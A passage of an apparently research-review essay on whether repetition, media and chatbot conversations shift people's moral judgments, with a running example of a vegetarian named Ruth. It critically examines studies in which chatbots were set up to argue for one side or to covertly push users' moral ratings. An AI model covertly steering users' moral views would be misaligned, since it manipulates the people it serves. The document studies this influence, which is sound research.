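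After the first year, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores fell only a little, from 0.53 to 0.44 over the next 11 years. Noise would produce this pattern, because it lowers the correlation at once and no further after that. If nobody's values really changed in the first year, 0.53 is the reliability of the scores, and the correlation between people's true values 12 years apart would be 0.44/0.53, about 0.83. Any real change in the first year would make the true figure lower.

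Younger people changed more. Over the 12 years, the average correlation was 0.34 for Millennials and 0.47 for Baby-boomers, and for benevolence among Millennials it was only 0.25. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found that values kept changing until about age 40 in two German panels. One panel followed peace activists and sympathizers for 18 years, and the other followed the general population for 26. As people aged, they cared more about others and about tradition and security, and less about success and power. A chatbot company that surveyed its users at 25 and again at 35 might therefore find that they had become more benevolent even if the chatbot had not influenced them.

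### The large change in views of same-sex relationships

A society's moral views can change even if few of its members change theirs, because older generations die and younger ones with different views replace them. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* gives an example from the General Social Survey. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries, including 55% of those aged 45 or over but only 25% of those aged 26 or under. Some 47 years later, only about a quarter of Americans favoured a ban, yet views within each generation had hardly changed. Kiley and Vaisey think generational replacement also explains most of the recent change in views on legalizing marijuana.

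Since 1973, the survey has asked Americans how wrong sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are, a question about moral judgment and not only about policy. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) divided this rise into change among people born in the same year and change from younger generations replacing older ones. They estimated how much acceptance changed with each survey year and each birth year, then multiplied the first estimate by the length of the period and the second by the change in the average birth year.

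| Period | Total rise (pp) | Change within generations | Generational replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | about 17 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | about 27 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | about 47 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

The parts don't add up exactly because the method fits straight lines to uneven change. Overall opinion barely changed until 1991 because people born in the same year were becoming less accepting while more accepting generations entered the population. After that, change within generations made up the larger part of the shift. From 2002 to 2018 it came to about 1.3 percentage points a year, so in a typical year roughly one person in a hundred, on balance, came to see nothing wrong with same-sex relationships.

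Most of these surveys questioned a fresh sample each time, so they cannot show directly that individuals changed their minds. Kiley and Vaisey provide some direct evidence. They used panels that followed the same people, and found lasting change on every gay-rights question. Together, the two sources are good evidence that many adults changed their judgment on an issue that much of the country saw as intensely moral. Neither source measured moral conviction, so we don't know whether people with the strongest convictions changed as much as the rest.

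We also don't know how many of the people who changed their minds reasoned their way to the new view. Kranjac and Wagmiller mention several possible causes, including a shift in public debate from religion to equal rights, the legalization of same-sex marriage, and more contact with openly gay people, in person and on television. The debate gave people arguments to weigh, but years of watching gay characters in a comedy may have changed some people just as much without giving them any arguments.

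## Studies of repeated, low-key exposure before chatbots

Repeated exposure can influence people even when nobody argues with them. Psychologists have studied its effects in laboratories since the 1960s, and communication researchers have looked for them in television and radio audiences. The laboratory effects are mostly small, and they are indirect evidence about moral convictions because they concern what people like, what people believe to be true, and how harshly people judge particular acts.

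### Liking what is familiar

People tend to like things more after encountering them several times, even if nothing good came of the earlier encounters. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named this the mere exposure effect in 1968. In a typical experiment, participants see unfamiliar drawings, faces or written characters, some once and others many times, and then rate how much they like each one. In a 1989 meta-analysis, Robert Bornstein found an average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking.

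A 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking generally followed an inverted U with repeated exposure, rising more and more slowly and eventually falling. The pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard.

Most of these experiments used material that people had no reason to care about. Repeated exposure to unpleasant things has less predictable effects. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* notes in its review of older research that repeated electric shocks can lead either to adaptation or to a much stronger reaction, depending on the shock. Ruth finds veal upsetting, so the mere exposure effect gives little reason to expect her to warm to it after reading fifty veal recipes.

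### Believing what is repeated

Repetition also makes statements seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Participants first read a set of statements, often trivia, whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of a mix of repeated and new statements. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.37 in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d adjusted for small samples.

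Repetition can make a statement seem more true even weeks later. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) had 567 people rate how true trivia statements were on a scale from 1 to 7, and repeated some of the statements immediately and others after a day, a week or a month. Repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The difference appeared at all four intervals but shrank as the delay grew.

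The usual explanation for why repetition makes statements more believable is that people process familiar statements more easily and mistake this ease for a sign of truth. However, *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that believing repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate when the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. If people respond to repetition as the model describes, they should respond more to it from a chatbot they have found reliable.

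In experiments cited by Ye and colleagues, repetition influenced people less if they had rated the statements' accuracy when they first read them. In another study, explicit labels such as "false" eliminated this influence. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, conclude that repetition increases belief even in implausible statements, but Ye and colleagues note that it did not do so reliably for extremely implausible ones.

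People also differ in how much repetition sways them. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) collected 108,600 judgments in two experiments, each with five sessions over 33 days, and found substantial and stable differences between participants. An average shift across a chatbot's users could therefore come mostly from the more susceptible ones.

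This matters for moral convictions because many of them rest partly on factual beliefs. Suppose a chatbot often mentions, while helping Ruth plan menus for guests, that cattle graze on land where nothing else would grow. She may come to believe this without checking it, and so find beef a little more defensible. But much of Ruth's objection is to the killing, to which facts about pasture are irrelevant.

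### Condemning familiar wrongs less

The finding closest to moral change is the moral repetition effect, in which people judge a misdeed less harshly when they have read about it before. Effron (2022) demonstrated it in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, which reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants from 55 nationalities. Participants read descriptions of wrongdoing, then rated some of the same misdeeds along with new ones. The misdeeds included sharing fake news, business misconduct, everyday wrongs and violations of moral foundations such as fairness and loyalty. Participants rated the familiar misdeeds as less unethical and less deserving of punishment than the new ones.

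Another laboratory also found the effect. In *True and Moral by Repetition*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) showed people flattering stereotypes, such as "Women are nurturing", for two seconds each. They then explained the harm in judging individuals by such stereotypes and asked how wrong it would be to apply each one to a new member of the group. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 90 people who answered this question gave an average of 42.1 for stereotypes they had just seen and 44.2 for new ones. The statistical evidence was fairly weak, but the exposure was also very brief.

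In these experiments, people gave their ratings soon after first reading the material. Outside the laboratory, days may pass between mentions of a scandal, and anger has time to recover. Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, therefore sent the descriptions to people's phones. For 15 days, participants in the United States received five headlines a day, one every two hours from late morning. They replied to each by rating how interesting it was from 1 to 6, and earned five cents per reply, which gave them a reason to read the headlines.

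The test headlines were false reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Each participant received eight of these, some only once and others every day, along with true headlines as filler. The 607 people who took part on day 16 rated the eight familiar wrongdoings and eight they had never seen. The researchers rotated the headlines between participants so that the familiar ones were not milder to begin with.

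Repetition led people to rate corporate wrongdoings as slightly less unethical, with familiar ones averaging 79.40 on a 100-point scale and new ones 80.85. The effect was about half as large as in comparable laboratory experiments. The same people rated the familiar headlines as slightly more likely to be true, at 51.1 against 47.3.

Several experiments measured the effect on the same 100-point scale. The two in the last rows come from the supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, where participants had seen each familiar headline twice before, from a different source each time.

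| Experiment | People | Earlier exposure | Drop in condemnation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effron, two experiments on business misconduct | 1,261 | Minutes before | 3.1 |
| Mattavelli and colleagues | 90 | Once, for two seconds | 2.1 |
| Pillai and colleagues | 607 | 1 to 15 texts over 15 days | 1.4 |
| Headlines from different news outlets | 1,003 | Twice, same session | 1.9 |
| Posts by different social media users | 807 | Twice, same session | 3.1 |

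None of these shifts would turn a wrong into something acceptable.

Even many repetitions may not add up to much. Effron had found that judgments softened between the first and second reading but not noticeably between the second and the sixth. With up to 16 views (15 texts and the final survey), Pillai and colleagues could estimate the curve better, and it flattened in the way a logarithm does:

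change in rating = −0.80 × ln(number of views)

Each doubling of the number of views lowers the rating by 0.80 × ln 2, or about 0.55 points, so going from one view to 16 (four doublings) lowers it by 2.2 points. If the same curve continued for a year, someone who read about the same misdeed every day would rate it 0.80 × ln 365, or about 4.7 points, more leniently than after the first reading. Nobody has tested the curve that far, so this figure only indicates the scale.

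The design also could not show whether two weeks of bad news about companies had made people more lenient towards corporate wrongdoing in general. It compared each person's ratings of familiar wrongdoings with their ratings of new ones. General leniency would have lowered both sets of ratings, so the difference between them would not have shown it. Such a change would matter more for moral convictions than getting used to one headline. To detect it, researchers would need a separate group that received other news.

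### Is dulled emotion the cause?

Effron proposes that people judge a wrong partly by how it makes them feel, and that the feeling weakens each time they read about it. In the phone study, participants reported less anger at familiar wrongdoings, and people who felt less anger gave milder ratings. In a statistical analysis, reduced anger accounted for 0.97 points of the 1.43-point effect, and a sense that the familiar wrongs were less unusual accounted for another 0.25.

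These figures don't establish what caused what. Participants rated their anger and the wrongness of the act in the same survey, and someone who had already decided that the act was not so bad might report less anger for that reason. Effron has better evidence from an experiment in which he told participants to base their judgments on reason, not emotion. The moral repetition effect disappeared, as it should if it works through emotion. But people told to reason may instead have judged more carefully and ignored how familiar the act was.

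In earlier experiments, people thought it less unethical to share a fake headline if they had seen it before, even when it was labeled as false and they did not believe it. Belief therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the effect.

Repetition can also push people towards condemnation, because a reader who sees many people discussing a scandal may infer that it is serious. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, tested this inference against the dulling of emotion in five experiments with 3,939 people. Reading about a wrongdoing from several sources usually made people more lenient. In one experiment, the researchers told participants that each repeated wrongdoing had drawn over a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled their emotions, but it no longer made their judgments more lenient.

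Emotion had the opposite role in the studies of moralization, where disgust at pictures of aborted fetuses raised moral conviction about abortion. The two findings are compatible if a shocking image has most of its effect the first few times someone sees it. The repetition studies measured judgments of particular acts, not moral conviction, so they don't show whether conviction also fades. Ruth could feel less each time she reads about slaughterhouses and still be just as sure that eating meat is wrong.

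### Television and radio

Television exposes people to its content for much longer than any laboratory study does. Cultivation research, which George Gerbner began in the late 1960s, starts from the idea that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. Heavy viewers of crime drama, for example, might overestimate how common violence is and trust strangers less. Researchers usually test the idea with surveys that compare the beliefs of heavy and light viewers.

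Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021), in *Television, Continuity, and Change*, combined five decades of this work and found an average correlation of about 0.1. At that correlation, a person who watched one standard deviation more television than average would differ from the average viewer by about a tenth of a standard deviation in belief or attitude, and viewing would explain about 1% of the variation between people.

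Television may not be the cause of even this small correlation. Fearful people may stay at home and watch more, and people who are old, ill or out of work may both watch more and trust less. Many of the surveys measured beliefs about the state of the world, such as the risk of being robbed, rather than beliefs about right and wrong.

Field experiments assign people to programs at random, so the results don't depend on who chooses to watch. In one published in 2009, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck randomly assigned about a dozen Rwandan communities to listen to one of two radio soap operas for a year. One followed two fictional villages in conflict, with messages about prejudice, violence and recovery from trauma. The other was about health, and its audience served as an active control. People listened in groups, as many Rwandans do.

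The drama about conflict changed listeners' view of what others in their community did and approved of, including on intermarriage and speaking up against authority, but did little to change their personal beliefs. It also changed their behaviour. When the researchers gave each group a stereo and a set of tapes to share, these listeners were more likely to discuss how to manage them together, while control groups tended to leave it to a local leader.

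This difference matters for moral conviction because someone who avoids meat by convention may change when her idea of the norm changes, but Ruth's conviction doesn't depend on what her neighbours eat. If the Rwandan result applies more widely, a year of stories could make her more tolerant in company, or quieter at family lunches, without changing her verdict on veal. The experiment had few communities, though, so it could have missed a modest change in beliefs.

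Another experiment by Broockman and Kalla, who also tested deep canvassing, did change individuals' political opinions. In September 2020 they paid a random selection of regular Fox News viewers, most of them strong conservatives, about $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week, and used quizzes to check that they had watched. After a month, these viewers differed from other Fox viewers in their knowledge of current events and some of their opinions. For instance, they were more supportive of voting by mail and more critical of how Donald Trump had handled the pandemic.

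This was partly because the two channels covered different subjects. Someone who watched only Fox News heard little about certain failures of the Trump administration and could not take them into account. A source can therefore influence opinions by what it leaves out, even if every statement it makes is accurate. But most of the viewers went back to Fox News when the payments ended, and the differences had largely faded by a follow-up about two months later. The study measured factual beliefs, policy opinions and views of politicians, but did not separately measure moral conviction.

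The boldest claim of lasting change concerns a single half-hour television programme, *The Great American Values Test*. Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Milton Rokeach and Joel Grube broadcast it in 1979 on the main channels in one area of Washington State, and used another city in the state, where it was not shown, for comparison. The presenters told viewers that Americans ranked freedom far above equality in a list of values, and suggested that people might care more about their own freedom than about other people's. The programme also promoted the value of a beautiful world, meaning concern for nature and the environment.

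The researchers reported that people who had watched without interruption ranked the target values higher weeks later than they had before. Some months after the broadcast, organizations working against racism, for women's equality in sport and for the environment wrote to residents asking for money. Uninterrupted viewers gave several times as much as people who had not watched. Because the letters seemed unrelated to the programme, the donations are harder to dismiss than survey answers.

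But viewers chose whether to watch and whether to answer the telephone halfway through, and people who sit through half an hour about equality may already be more generous to such causes. The comparison with another city helps only a little, because two cities can differ in many ways. The programme was also far from low-key. It confronted viewers with a possible contradiction in their own values, and someone who thought this over and decided to care more about equality would have revised her values rather than drifted.

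### What carries over to chatbots

Unlike the texted headlines, chatbots rarely repeat themselves word for word. But if a chatbot has a stable default leaning, its answers about dinner, pets and leather shoes might all reflect a similar outlook. It is unclear whether this variety would strengthen or weaken the effect of repetition. The effect of one repeated headline levelled off quickly, but *The "multiple exposure effect"* reports that several exposures to different content with a similar bias can produce increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. Those outcomes are political, and a person's view of a candidate is usually easier to change than a conviction like Ruth's.

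Unlike a radio drama, a chatbot can also answer questions. If Ruth asks whether cattle really graze on land where nothing else would grow, its answer may correct her belief or give her a reason to keep it. Judging a claim's accuracy when first encountering it weakens the illusory truth effect, but many users will not stop to do this when the claim is a passing remark in a recipe.

Replies could strengthen or weaken anger. If Ruth complains about her brother's veal every week, repeating the story may make it bother her less each time. A chatbot that sympathizes each time might keep her angry instead. We can't tell from the moral repetition experiments which to expect, since nobody responded to the participants.

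Because a chatbot adapts to each user, its influence may also be less social than radio's. Everyone in a Rwandan listening group heard the same episode and knew the others had heard it, which may partly explain why the drama changed their sense of the local norm. Ruth talks to the chatbot in private and doesn't know what it told her brother. She might still treat its answers as a guide to what most people think. If so, its calm tone about meat could affect her idea of the norm, much as familiarity made corporate wrongdoing seem less unusual.

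People choose to use chatbots and decide what to ask them. A vegetarian who asks for vegetarian menus will mostly get them, so Ruth may read less about meat from a chatbot than she would in a food magazine. She can also stop using a chatbot whose attitude annoys her, just as the Fox News viewers returned to their usual channel. But those viewers had to be paid to watch CNN for a month, while someone who finds a chatbot useful may keep using it for years. Even if a source affects people's views only while they use it, a chatbot could affect their views for most of that time.

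Choice also makes the effects harder to measure. If heavy chatbot users were more relaxed about eating meat than light users, the difference might have existed before they started using chatbots, and the same problem arises with heavy television viewers. Random assignment deals with this, and researchers have since used it to test subtly slanted answers and weeks of repeated chatbot use.

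## Experiments in which chatbots discuss moral cases

Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested its influence on moral judgment in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. In December 2022, they asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. A week later, they showed these answers to Americans, who then judged one of two trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge case, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

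Most people think it is wrong to push the stranger, but 63% of participants who read ChatGPT's advice in favour of the sacrifice approved of it, compared with 25% of those who read its advice against it. Among participants told that the same answers came from a human moral advisor, 72% and 17% approved, respectively. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without advice, but the judgments they thought they would have made still depended on which advice they had read.

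The experiment probably overestimated the effect. Of 1,851 participants, the researchers analysed only the 767 who correctly named both the advisor and the advice, and people who follow advice may be more likely to remember it. Nobody judged the cases without advice, so we can't tell whether most of the effect came from one kind of advice. Participants also read a screenshot and gave a single verdict rather than having a conversation.

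### Everyday dilemmas

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used dilemmas that someone might really take to a chatbot, unlike the choice of whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. British participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

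In the first of three studies, 189 people judged six such dilemmas after reading advice written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Some participants got only selfish advice and others only altruistic advice. Some believed the advice came from the model, and others believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the model but followed both about equally.

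The second study had 490 participants, who judged a dilemma before and after receiving advice. In between, they put their own questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave half of them useful answers and, on the researchers' instructions, gave the rest useless ones. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the useless version 71 points lower on a 100-point scale. The researchers then presented advice on the dilemma, which they had prepared beforehand, as if it came from AdviceAI. Compared with altruistic advice, selfish advice moved answers about 24 points towards the selfish option. The usefulness of AdviceAI's earlier answers made no detectable difference. The researchers had picked two dilemmas on which advice had worked in the first study,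 so the average effect across everyday dilemmas is probably smaller.

In the third study, 663 people talked with the useful version and then received selfish advice. A third read the original advice, with its reasons. Another third read a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make the text equally long. The rest read absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at a low price. The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it. The original advice was not significantly more persuasive than the bare recommendation.

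### Deference or reasons

Suppose a chatbot tells Ruth that eating mussels isn't wrong. She might accept this because the chatbot says so, which philosophers call deference. Or she might consider what it tells her about a mussel's nervous system and find the argument sound. Only the second would be revision, because deference doesn't require her to weigh any reasons.

Both processes could produce the same rating, but removing the reasons from the advice should help tell them apart. Advice without reasons should move people less if they are weighing the arguments, but about as much if they are deferring. Landes and colleagues found that it moved people about as much.

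Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the bridge experiment and got the same result. They deleted the arguments from some of ChatGPT's old answers and analysed the judgments of 1,269 people. With the arguments, 70% approved of pushing the stranger after advice in favour and 27% after advice against. Without them, the figures were 77% and 23%. Participants rated the advice as more plausible when it came with an argument, but they were no more likely to follow it. The paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, later appeared as *Justification optional*.

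Krügel and colleagues suggest that dilemmas are unpleasant to think about, and that people welcome any advice that settles the matter and find it plausible afterwards. Landes and colleagues think that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if it does. This would explain why absurd reasons backfired, and why AdviceAI's earlier nonsense did no harm, since the later advice looked sensible on its own.

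There are other ways to read the laptop result. The neutral restatement repeated that the laptop would sell for $300 online instead of $200, which is most of the argument for the selfish choice. A recommendation may also prompt people to think of their own reasons. The results also don't rule out a small effect from the chatbot's reasons. Combined, the groups given good reasons and no reasons moved 8.4 points on average, which implies that the group given good reasons moved about 10 points and the group given none moved about 7. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers designed the study to detect an effect of d = 0.25, so it could have missed a smaller one.

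Two research teams using very different cases found that chatbots' recommendations changed people's moral judgments even without a supporting argument. Someone who defers to a chatbot has little reason to keep the new view when the next advisor disagrees, and Landes and colleagues expect that the effects they observed may be short-lived. But repeated deference could gradually change the values of someone who consults the same chatbot every week.

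### Trust and influence

People who distrust a chatbot's moral advice may still follow it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) tested this most widely, with 6,896 people in 12 countries. It reports that people generally trusted human moral advisors more than artificial ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian (aimed at the best overall outcome). They still moved their judgments towards the artificial advisor's view, especially when its advice was deontological (appealing to moral rules or duties).

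*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) also found, in four earlier studies with 2,604 participants, that people trusted artificial advisors less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an artificial advisor's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human advisor.

The distrust doesn't seem to reflect the quality of the advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared the New York Times ethics columnist's answers to readers' dilemmas with those of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The 187 judges, who included business students, scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful. When they had to choose, 57% preferred GPT-4's advice.

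Surveys of trust in chatbots are therefore a poor guide to how much chatbots influence people. Ruth might sincerely tell a pollster that she would never take moral advice from a machine and still adopt its view of her brother's veal.

### Chatbots that argue from a moral theory

Most experiments so far have used a few sentences of advice. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people discuss 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued consistently from one moral theory. They instructed one version to reason from moral rules and another from outcomes. They then measured people's tendencies to judge by rules against harm (deontological) or by overall outcomes (utilitarian).

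A verdict on a single dilemma can't separate these inclinations. Someone who refuses to push the stranger may care strongly about the rule against killing, or may not care much about the five people on the track. Lyu and colleagues therefore used process dissociation, a method that compares two kinds of dilemma. In incongruent dilemmas, a harmful act produces the better outcome, so rules and outcomes conflict. For example, an officer might torture a prisoner to find a bomb that would kill dozens. In congruent dilemmas, a similar act achieves too little to justify it, as when the officer tortures the prisoner to find a stolen bicycle. Rules and outcomes then both favour rejecting the act.

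The method assumes that outcomes decide a person's verdict with probability U. When they don't, the rule against harm decides it with probability D, and if neither does, the person accepts the act. In congruent dilemmas, the probability of rejection is therefore U + (1 − U) × D. In incongruent dilemmas, a person guided by outcomes accepts the act, so the probability of rejection is only (1 − U) × D. Solving for the two inclinations gives:

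U = P(reject, congruent) − P(reject, incongruent)

D = P(reject, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose Ruth rejects the harmful act in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 60% of incongruent ones. Her utilitarian inclination is U = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and her deontological inclination is D = 0.60 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.86. Suppose her brother also rejects the act in 60% of incongruent dilemmas, so those dilemmas alone would not distinguish the two. If he rejects it in 60% of congruent dilemmas as well, he has U = 0 and D = 0.60.

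The scores are sensitive to single answers, because each participant judged only ten dilemmas of each kind. If Ruth accepted one more harmful act in the incongruent set, her U would rise from 0.30 to 0.40. The second formula is also undefined when U equals 1, because it would divide by zero. Lyu and colleagues therefore excluded one person from their first study and four from their second. If the outcome-based chatbot had completely persuaded these people, leaving them out slightly understates its effect.

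### Two weeks after the discussion

In the first study, 124 people judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Participants averaged about 49 exchanges each across all 20 dilemmas. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The scores below are standardized, and 0 is the average over all participants and all three occasions.

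| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (60 people) | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based (64 people) | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the moral inclination it argued from, deontological or utilitarian, and did not significantly change the other. Right after the discussion, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in deontological inclination and by almost one in utilitarian inclination. These are large shifts by the standards of persuasion research.

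The study had no group without a persuading chatbot, so some of the change within each group could come from judging the same dilemmas repeatedly. Comparing the two groups is safer because the researchers assigned people to them at random. Immediately after the discussion, the rule-based group's deontological score had risen by 0.88 more than the other group's. At follow-up the difference was 0.50, so 57% of the effect remained. The difference in utilitarian inclination fell from 1.00 to 0.83, so 83% remained. The abstract's description of "only slight decay" is reasonable for the outcome-based chatbot but generous for the rule-based one.

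Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting difference as evidence that people had internalized the principles. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed, so someone who had concluded with a chatbot's help that torture was acceptable in the bomb case might simply have remembered that verdict two weeks later. The researchers chose the two-week gap to limit the influence of memory, but people may well remember a case they have argued about better than one they have only read. New dilemmas at follow-up would have shown whether participants had changed how they judge moral cases or only their verdicts on these 20.

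### From dilemmas to policies

In a second study, Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to discuss the dilemmas with the rule-based chatbot, discuss them with the outcome-based chatbot, or judge them alone. The last group provides the comparison that the first study lacked, but it was not an active control, because its members did not talk with a chatbot about something else. People who had talked with the rule-based chatbot had a stronger deontological inclination (d = 0.77) and a weaker utilitarian one (d = −0.75) than those who judged alone. The outcome-based chatbot strengthened utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67). The researchers did not follow up with participants later.

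Participants then considered 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including freedom of choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, restrictions on gun ownership, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. They rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and how likely they were to vote for it. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot reduced agreement with 10 of the policies and willingness to vote for each of the 11. They found no such effect for the outcome-based chatbot.

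These effects come from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much a treatment changes an outcome through an intermediate variable. The rule-based group scored 0.63 points higher on deontological inclination than the group that judged alone. For abortion, the estimated effect on agreement through this inclination was −0.52 points. Dividing −0.52 by 0.63 implies that each additional point of deontological inclination went with about 0.83 points less agreement. The other significant effects on agreement ranged from −0.22 to −0.44.

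Random assignment supports only the first half of that calculation. The chatbot raised people's deontological scores, but opposition to abortion rights or gun restrictions was not randomly assigned, and people with high scores may have opposed them for other reasons, such as religion. Some people are also more inclined to say no, so they would reject more harmful acts in the dilemmas and more of the policies. This would link the two even if neither influenced the other. An indirect effect can be statistically significant even when two groups agree with a policy equally on average.

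Agreement fell on policies from both sides of politics. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with stronger deontological inclinations avoid taking part in anything that might be wrong, and so prefer to leave existing policy alone. They could have tested this by wording some proposals as a defence of existing policy, but they presented all 11 as new. Many Americans have moral convictions about abortion or the death penalty, so these questions are more relevant to moral conviction than most dilemmas are. But the researchers did not measure conviction, and a shift of half a point in agreement could have come mostly from people who were unsure.

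### Can a five-minute conversation have a growing effect?

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that the effects of a short conversation lasted for two weeks and even strengthened. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, 47 of whom answered the follow-up.

Each participant rated eight short scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating a scenario, the participant spoke for five minutes with a chatbot, then rated it again. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating without revealing its aim. For the other four, which served as a within-person active control, it chatted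 about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random.

| Scenarios | First rating | After conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
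| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Only 26 of the returning participants had rated any of their four discussed scenarios low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. During the session, ratings moved in the intended direction, by half a point when the chatbot argued for leniency and by 1.25 points when it argued for strictness. Opinions about how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed much less consistently.

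Teng and colleagues found no significant difference between ratings right after the conversation and ratings at follow-up two weeks later, whether the chatbot had argued for leniency (p = 0.69) or strictness (p > 0.99). The claim that the effect strengthened is based on ratings being further from their starting point at follow-up than right after the conversation. Ratings in the leniency condition fell by a further 0.17 points during the two weeks, but ratings of the scenarios that nobody had tried to change also fell.

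### How much regression to the mean could explain

The claim that the effect lasted needs scrutiny, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale and regression to the mean would move them the same way.

The size of the regression depends on how well first and second ratings correlate without any persuasion. If this reliability is r, the expected second rating is:

expected rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

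First ratings averaged 6.06 among the people who returned. The paper doesn't give a reliability for the scenarios, so this example uses an assumed value of 0.66, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for sacrificial dilemmas.

For the scenarios on which the chatbot argued for leniency, the expected second rating is 6.06 + 0.66 × (7.48 − 6.06), or about 7.00. Ratings would therefore fall by 0.48 points even if the chatbot had no influence, compared with the 0.67-point fall that Teng and colleagues observed after two weeks. For strictness, the expected second rating is 6.06 + 0.66 × (3.19 − 6.06), or about 4.17, a rise of 0.98 points compared with the observed 1.48. Regression to the mean would then account for about 70% of the change at follow-up.

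With an assumed reliability of 0.80, it would account for about 40%. The calculation also treats all the scenarios as equally bad on average. If people gave the teacher a high rating because hitting pupils really is worse than favouring friends in a ball game, that rating would tend to fall less.

The paper's main control analysis doesn't solve the problem of regression to the mean. For their persuasion index, Teng and colleagues counted any movement towards the middle as a success for the persuading chatbot. In the control condition, however, they counted every rise as positive and every fall as negative. Regression would therefore raise the index for the persuading chatbot, while in the control condition rises and falls would partly cancel out.

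In a more informative supplementary check, Teng and colleagues divided the control scenarios into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5, and compared each set with the scenarios on which the chatbot had argued in the corresponding direction. During the session, ratings changed only where the chatbot had tried to change them. The immediate effect is therefore unlikely to be regression to the mean, which makes sense because people can remember a rating they gave a few minutes earlier.

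Over the next two weeks, ratings of control scenarios that had been rated highly also fell (p = 0.005), which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. Ratings of the scenarios on which the chatbot had argued for leniency did not fall significantly further. Teng and colleagues conclude that persuasion persisted independently of regression. But if the control ratings fell while the others stayed about the same, the gap between them narrowed, which means the effect was weakening. The paper doesn't report how much ratings changed from first rating to follow-up in persuaded and control scenarios that started at similar levels, a comparison that would settle the matter.

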